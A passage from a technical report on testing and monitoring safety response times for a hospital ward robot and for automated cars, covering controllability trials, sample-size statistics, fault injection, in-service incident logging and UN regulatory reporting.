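The window for a patient standing 4 metres away was 2.7 seconds. If the patient walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, they come 1.9 metres closer while it brakes, and the window falls to 0.48 seconds. The statement has to use the shorter time. It also assumes that, at a doorway, someone steps out half a metre ahead of the robot and stands still. At 0.5 m/s, the robot travels 15 centimetres while the monitor reacts and another 12.5 while braking, so it stops more than 20 centimetres from the person. At 1.2 m/s, it would hit them, so the requirement should include the speed limit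 at doorways.

The hospital should also write down what the stop cannot prevent. If someone steps out 20 centimetres in front of the robot, it will still be moving at about 0.4 m/s when it touches them. A patient who keeps walking towards the robot at a doorway may also reach it before it has stopped. The hospital can accept such contact and fit a padded bumper, slow the robot further or keep it out of that corridor, but it can choose only if the statement mentions these cases.

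The robot must brake at 1.0 m/s² or more to stop within the stated distances. The upper limit is 1.5 m/s², because harder braking may make the medicines slide or cause a porter walking close behind to run into the robot.

The 90 seconds come from the evacuation plan. If the first beds reach the robot two minutes after the alarm and the robot needs up to 30 seconds to drive 15 metres to a bay, someone has to decide within the first 90 seconds whether it should move. Even the colleague who expected to need 10 seconds to reach the stop button has time to do this. The robot should not drive off by itself when the alarm sounds, because the nurse may know that smoke is coming from the direction of the bay or that a patient is lying on the floor.

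If nobody decides, the robot releases its wheels, which leaves 30 seconds for the first person who arrives to push it aside. This default is safe only on a level floor, since a robot with free wheels would roll down a ramp. The hospital must therefore rewrite the default before extending the operating domain to a sloping corridor. When a nurse sends the robot to a bay, the first requirement still applies on the way, so the robot stops for anyone who steps out, even during an evacuation.

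## Testing the stated numbers and keeping them true in service

Under the hospital's requirement, the ward robot's monitor has 0.3 seconds to start the brakes, and the nurse in charge has 90 seconds to decide whether the robot should move. Both limits need testing before the robot arrives on the ward and again while it works there. People and machines need different tests, because an experimenter can surprise a person only once but can trigger a brake thousands of times.

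### Testing whether people respond in time

If a car maker relies on the driver to prevent harm, ISO (2018) requires the safety concept to specify what the driver has to do and which controls are available to do it. Tests can then check whether real users take those actions.

The participants should resemble those users. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) reports a simulator experiment with 24 students and researchers from a university, aged 23 to 36, and notes that such a uniform group limits how widely the results apply. In *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions*, Cao, Griffon and colleagues (2021) ask developers whether their sample reflects differences in age, gender, background and experience with automation. They also ask whether an elderly, ill or motion-sick driver could control the car after a failure.

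Each participant should face only one unexpected event, because drivers respond faster the second time. If they take 3.6 seconds at the first request and 2.6 seconds at each later one, the average over five requests is 2.8 seconds, which is 0.8 seconds too short for a first real emergency.

Repeated trials also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the same person tends to respond in a similar way each time. If n people each complete k trials, and ρ is the correlation between one person's results, the trials are worth about as much as

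nk/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 drivers, five trials each and a correlation of 0.6, 100 trials are worth about 29.

The tester should write down the pass criterion before the first trial, because anyone who has seen the results can choose a threshold that the machine meets. The criterion should cover the quality of the response as well as its speed, since a driver who brakes within two seconds but swerves into an occupied lane has not controlled the situation.

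### A track test with 39 drivers

*Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments* (Wiggerich) describes a test of this kind by BASt, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. The 39 participants were 19 to 68 years old and had never used driver assistance that steers or controls speed continuously. They believed they were judging the comfort of a new car. Each followed another car round a test track for about 30 minutes in a Tesla Model 3, 20 of them using Autopilot and 19 driving manually.

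On the last lap, an experimenter placed a crash target in the lane. The car in front drove towards it at 60 km/h and swerved away about one second before reaching it. The Tesla could not avoid the target without the driver's help, even with its automatic emergency braking. Because of a bend in the track, participants could see the target for at least 10 seconds before they would have hit it.

BASt had set three criteria, and a group had to meet all of them:

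- No driver hits the target.
- The group's mean for the shortest time to collision is above 1 second.
- The experimenter in the passenger seat rates every response below 7 on an 11-point scale of danger.

| | Autopilot | Manual driving |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 20 | 19 |
| Drivers who hit the target | 3 | 0 |
| Mean shortest time to collision | 1.26 s | 3.79 s |
| Drivers with less than 1 s | 50% | 0% |
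| Responses rated critical or dangerous | 20% | 0% |
| Result | Failed | Passed |

The Autopilot group met the second criterion even though half its drivers came within a second of a collision. One cautious driver, who came no closer than 6.3 seconds, raised the group's mean. Without that driver, the mean would have been just under 1 second. Wiggerich suggests using the median or the lowest quarter instead, which would have revealed the problem.

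All the drivers had their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. Manual drivers often slowed down when they first saw the target, and some changed lanes before the car in front did. Most Autopilot drivers waited for the system to act or warn them. Wiggerich suspects that the controls contributed to this waiting, because a driver who wanted a longer gap had to either press a button several times or brake, and braking switched the assistance off.

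The difference in collisions, three against none, was not statistically significant, but the difference in time to collision was. The test also involved only one system and people who had used it for half an hour, so it cannot show how the system's regular users would respond.

### How many successes are enough

The first criterion, that nobody may crash, comes from the *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), a voluntary code from the European car industry project RESPONSE 3. Under its rule, if all 20 drivers in a representative sample control a situation, at least 85 per cent of the driver population can control it.

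The rule depends on a short calculation. If exactly 85 per cent of drivers could control the situation, the chance that 20 randomly chosen drivers would all succeed is 0.85²⁰, or 0.039. A tester who sees 20 successes can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the true share is higher. In general, the number of successes needed to show a share p without a single failure is

n ≥ ln 0.05/ln p

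| Share of drivers to show | Drivers needed if none fails | Drivers needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 19 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

By the same method, the BASt results for 19 manual drivers support a minimum success rate of 85 per cent, but 17 successes among 20 Autopilot drivers support a minimum of only 66 per cent. A mixed sample also provides little evidence about a small group within it. If 20 participants include two people over 70 and both succeed, the test supports a minimum of just 22 per cent for that age group.

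A manufacturer can defeat the rule by repeating the test until the system passes. A system that 90 per cent of drivers can control has a 12 per cent chance of 20 successes in a row. With five attempts, the chance of passing at least once rises to 48 per cent. The report should therefore list every attempt, including those the manufacturer abandoned.

### Evidence for the most favourable classes

ISO 26262 classes a hazard as "normally controllable", or C2, if between 90 and 99 per cent of drivers can avoid it. ISO accepts 20 successes out of 20 as adequate evidence for C2, but that result shows only that at least 85 per cent of drivers can avoid the hazard. A hazard that 12 per cent of drivers cannot avoid belongs in C3, but has about an 8 per cent chance of passing this test as C2.

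Class C1 requires that more than 99 per cent of drivers can control the situation, and showing this takes a test with at least 299 drivers. ISO concedes that such a test may not be feasible and allows expert judgement instead, so weaker evidence can justify the less demanding safety level.

RESPONSE 3 also accepts an expert panel or a recommendation from the development team as final proof of controllability. Research offers limited support for relying on experts. *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*, by Galaske, Farid and Bengler, compared experts with untrained participants in a simulator and found no advantage for the experts in its sample. The paper also points out that the code sets no measurable requirements for an expert review.

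Motorcycle tests with expert riders give a more favourable impression, but a fault that an expert corrects easily may still throw a novice off the motorcycle. In *ISO 26262 Controllability Evaluation Technique by Expert Riders*, Kawakoshi, Kobayashi and Hasegawa (2015) had experts experience faults on real motorcycles, and the riders gave similar ratings. All of them rated unintended slowing in a bend as C0, controllable in general, at every deceleration tested.

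A manufacturer without data from 299 drivers can classify the hazard as C2 and build the electronics to the higher level. This costs more, but it reduces the harm if the panel is overconfident.

Simulators make a sample of 299 drivers affordable, but drivers may respond faster in a simulator than on the road. Testers can check this by repeating the scenario with a smaller group on a track. If the drivers on the track take half a second longer, the 299 successes no longer prove 99 per cent controllability in the real car.

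Tests that simulate the drivers as well give even weaker evidence. *Simulation-Based Application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (2025) reports that the driver could regain control in 22 of 50 simulated test cases, or 44 per cent, and warns that its probabilities apply only to the conditions simulated. The 44 per cent is a share of the cases the engineers chose, not of drivers. Adding 50 easy cases would have raised it to 72 per cent without any change to the car or the simulated driver.

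### Testing the automatic side

The sample-size arithmetic also applies to machines. Shinde and colleagues argue that the probabilistic idea behind controllability still holds when a vehicle's fallback replaces the driver. Engineers can run far more trials on a fallback than on people, and they can cause the faults themselves.

Deliberately causing faults is called fault injection. ISO notes that tests of whether a system can handle a hazard should take account of the kind of fault, such as whether it is brief or permanent. For the ward robot, a test plan might include these:

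| Injected fault | Correct response |
|---|---|
| The distance sensor keeps repeating its last reading | The robot recognises that the data are out of date and stops |
| The sensor drops out for 0.2 s, then recovers | The robot brakes, and resumes only when the path has been clear for 3 s |
| The navigation software commands full speed towards a person | The monitor brakes anyway |
| Other software overloads the processor | The brakes still start within 0.3 s |
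| The monitor crashes | The robot stops and holds still |

Timing should start when the engineer injects the fault, not when the robot reports it. The test should also include the fault's side effects, which Boeing left out when it tested MCAS.

Engineers should measure the whole delay, for example from the moment a dummy enters the robot's path to the moment the robot starts braking. Testing each stage separately can hide late responses. If each of five independent stages meets its limit 99 per cent of the time, at least one is late in almost 5 per cent of runs. Engineers should time the runs with an external camera or sensor, because a frozen processor may also stop the robot's own clock.

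To show that 99.9 per cent of responses start within 0.3 seconds, engineers need 2,995 trials with no late response. At ten seconds each, the trials take a little over eight hours on a test bench. Engineers should vary the temperature, battery level and computing load, because 2,995 nearly identical trials give little evidence of how quickly a robot will respond on a hot afternoon on a busy ward.

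Published tests are often much smaller. In Ding and colleagues' 12 tests with a cut radio link, the humanoid took at most 1.3 seconds to stop. Twelve tests show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 78 per cent of such stops take no longer than that. They are useful evidence that the stop works, but too few to be a good basis for deciding how close people may stand.

Missed and needless interventions should be counted separately. Suppose a monitor faces 1,000 staged hazards and 100,000 harmless situations, misses 10 of the hazards and brakes needlessly 50 times. It is right 99.94 per cent of the time, but a monitor that never braked would be right 99 per cent of the time while missing every hazard. The useful figures are one miss per 100 hazards and one needless stop per 2,000 harmless situations. The hospital can convert the second figure into needless stops per shift.

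Trials should concentrate on the limits of the operating domain and the response envelope. For the ward robot, these include the heaviest and lightest loads, the highest and lowest permitted speeds, a full and a nearly empty battery, and new and worn tyres. Four conditions with two extremes each give 16 combinations. At 59 trials per combination, enough to show 95 per cent, the plan needs 944 stops. Engineers should also test just outside the limits, to find out whether the robot refuses an excessive load or carries it and stops too late.

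ISO/IEC also say that tests of control should account for how the machine transfers control. A nurse may press the stop button while the monitor is already braking the robot, or grab the robot just as it starts to move again. Testing one command at a time would miss any conflict between commands.

### Monitoring the numbers in service

RESPONSE 3's code ends at the start of production. Cao and colleagues added a phase after production starts, in which manufacturers look for misuse, declining driving skills and long-term changes in behaviour. They also ask whether the manufacturer can measure which other activities drivers take up, since privacy rules or missing sensors may prevent it.

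A collision-free record from a single machine is weak evidence of a low collision rate. If an event has not happened in N hours, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/N per hour, at 95 per cent confidence. A ward robot that works 10 hours a day needs almost three years to reach 10,000 hours, and a clean record would show only, at the same confidence, that its true rate is below about three collisions per 10,000 hours.

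Operators therefore need to log events that happen more often. The most informative figure is the time remaining in the window when the response begins. In an open corridor, the ward robot's window is 0.48 seconds and its monitor may use up to 0.3, so at least 0.18 seconds should remain. If that margin shrinks from month to month, the hospital can act before anyone is hurt.

The thresholds in the next table are invented, but an operator should choose such values before the machine enters service.

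| Event to log | Details | Revise the window or envelope when |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Cause, who acted, time remaining | Less than 0.1 s remains in more than 1% of overrides |
| Near miss | Smallest distance, speed, what each person saw | Two happen at the same place |
| Unanswered takeover request | Time allowed, driver's state, what the fallback did | 30 or more of 2,000 requests go unanswered |
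| Nuisance intervention | Operator's reason for calling it needless | The rate doubles, or staff start switching the function off |
| Response outside the envelope | Measured braking, speed and distance | It happens once |

The threshold of 30 assumes that the manufacturer designed for 99 per cent of drivers to respond in time. In that case, about 20 of 2,000 requests would go unanswered, and chance alone would produce 30 or more only about 2 per cent of the time. A monthly check would therefore give roughly one false alarm every four years. Once a figure passes its threshold, the operator should slow the machine or restrict where it works before investigating.

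### Reporting duties and the UN's indicators

UN Regulation No. 157 requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones to the approval authority. Each car also has to record when it issues a transition demand, starts a fallback or emergency manoeuvre, or suppresses the driver's input. An investigator can use these records to count unanswered requests, but because the times are in whole seconds, can't reliably tell a response after 2.1 seconds from one after 2.9.

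In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes in which automated driving or level 2 assistance was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The order covers only crashes, so the reports don't include how many collisions drivers prevented or how much time those drivers had left.

The new UN rules on automated driving require monitoring and reporting in service, but governments are still working on the definitions. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed objective, measurable criteria for each class of reportable event, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The Commission also wants findings from service to lead to corrective action and a review of the approval. Some of the proposed thresholds use the sudden change in a vehicle's speed during a crash, which measures how severe the crash was but not whether there was time to prevent it.

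The United Kingdom listed gaps in the same rules. The definition of "critical occurrence" is logically inconsistent, some units are undefined, and the rules do not require a remote termination to be recorded. Without that record, investigators may be unable to tell whether a vehicle stopped by itself or because someone disabled its automated driving from an operations centre.

A separate Commission paper covers safety performance indicators. These include lagging indicators, which count outcomes such as crashes and injuries, and leading indicators, which count earlier signs such as near misses and risky behaviour. Researchers tested possible leading indicators on SHRP2, a large set of recordings of ordinary American drivers that includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. They measured how well each indicator distinguishes crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better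 than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Indicator | Score |
|---|---|
| Distance to the vehicle ahead | 0.883 |
| Time to collision | 0.832 |

If someone picks a crash and a stretch of normal driving at random, the distance indicator ranks the crash as more dangerous about 88 per cent of the time. This is accurate enough to detect when a fleet's driving is becoming riskier, but not to judge a single event. Normal driving is so much more common than crashes that most of the moments the indicator flags will be harmless.

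The recordings also show human drivers. An automated car may follow more closely because it reacts faster, or keep its distance and still fail to recognise a stopped vehicle. The Commission plans to extend the analysis to other data, including field data. Neither indicator includes the time a person or monitor needs, so an operator still has to log the time remaining.

### What invalidates a tested number

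A test result applies only to the machine, people and place that the engineers tested, and wear alone can make it wrong. The ward robot's window of 0.48 seconds assumes braking at 1.0 m/s². If worn brakes slow the robot at only 0.8 m/s², the window falls to 0.25 seconds, which is less than the monitor may take. The robot can then hit a patient even though its software works as it did in the test.

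| Change | What it can alter | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Software or model update | Detection, delay, warnings, driving style | Delays, missed hazards and nuisance stops, and drivers' responses if the car behaves differently |
| New users | Time needed | Timed trials with the new group |
| New site | Lines of sight, slopes, grip, crowding | Detection distances and stops on the new floor |
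| Wear | Braking, grip, sensor range | Regular stops with a full load |
| Longer network delay | Remote responses and detection of a lost link | The slowest delays on the actual route at busy times |
| Same software in another vehicle | Stopping distance, view from the sensors | The whole chain from sensor to brake |

The last change may become common. In October 2026, the United Kingdom presented a paper with initial ideas for approving an automated driving system as a separate unit, as authorities already do for tyres and lights. A supplier could then avoid repeating the full assessment for every type of vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the paper lists validation in the vehicle as one of the proposed approaches. This validation is essential because a heavier van with the same software needs more room to stop.

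An update that improves the car can make the stated takeover time wrong. If the update halves the number of takeover requests, drivers may need longer to answer the rest because they get less practice, an effect known as the irony of automation. The manufacturer would then have to test drivers again.

### Changes to learned driving systems

Manufacturers cannot repeat a test with 299 drivers for every monthly update. UN Regulation No. 156 requires them to manage updates through an approved process and check whether each one affects a function that an authority has approved. If an update does, they must return to the authority before releasing it.

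The effects of an update are easier to check in conventional software, where an engineer can often trace which functions a changed line affects. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in any situation, including those where the developers intended no change. The new version may perform better on average but miss a type of obstacle that the old one recognised.

End-to-end systems make this harder because a single AI model does the whole driving task, from perception to decisions. In the paper it submitted in October 2026, Japan says these systems respond flexibly to traffic and cost less, since they depend less on detailed maps. It also describes concerns that people can see little of how the model reaches a decision, that results are hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident.

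If the same scene can produce different responses, one successful run proves little, and engineers have to repeat the test many times with small variations. If nobody can find the cause of a failure, the developer can't confirm a repair by inspection and can show only that the failure no longer occurs in a large number of trials. Some of those trials need to use scenes the developer has never seen, because a model trained on the test scenes may pass them without having improved on others.

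Japan suggests that the UN group first identify the issues, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own rules, and only then amend the text. It does not yet propose specific requirements. In the United States, NHTSA's planned voluntary guidance may include chapters on testing methods, data monitoring and improvements after deployment. ISO/IEC's specification on controllability has separate requirements for systems that continue to learn in use.

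Until such rules exist, a separate runtime monitor can limit how much manufacturers must retest after an update. If the update leaves the monitor, its sensors and the brakes unchanged, their measured delays and stopping distances still apply. Engineers still have to confirm that the new model does not slow the monitor by using more of a shared processor, or drive the vehicle into situations where the monitor can no longer stop it in time.
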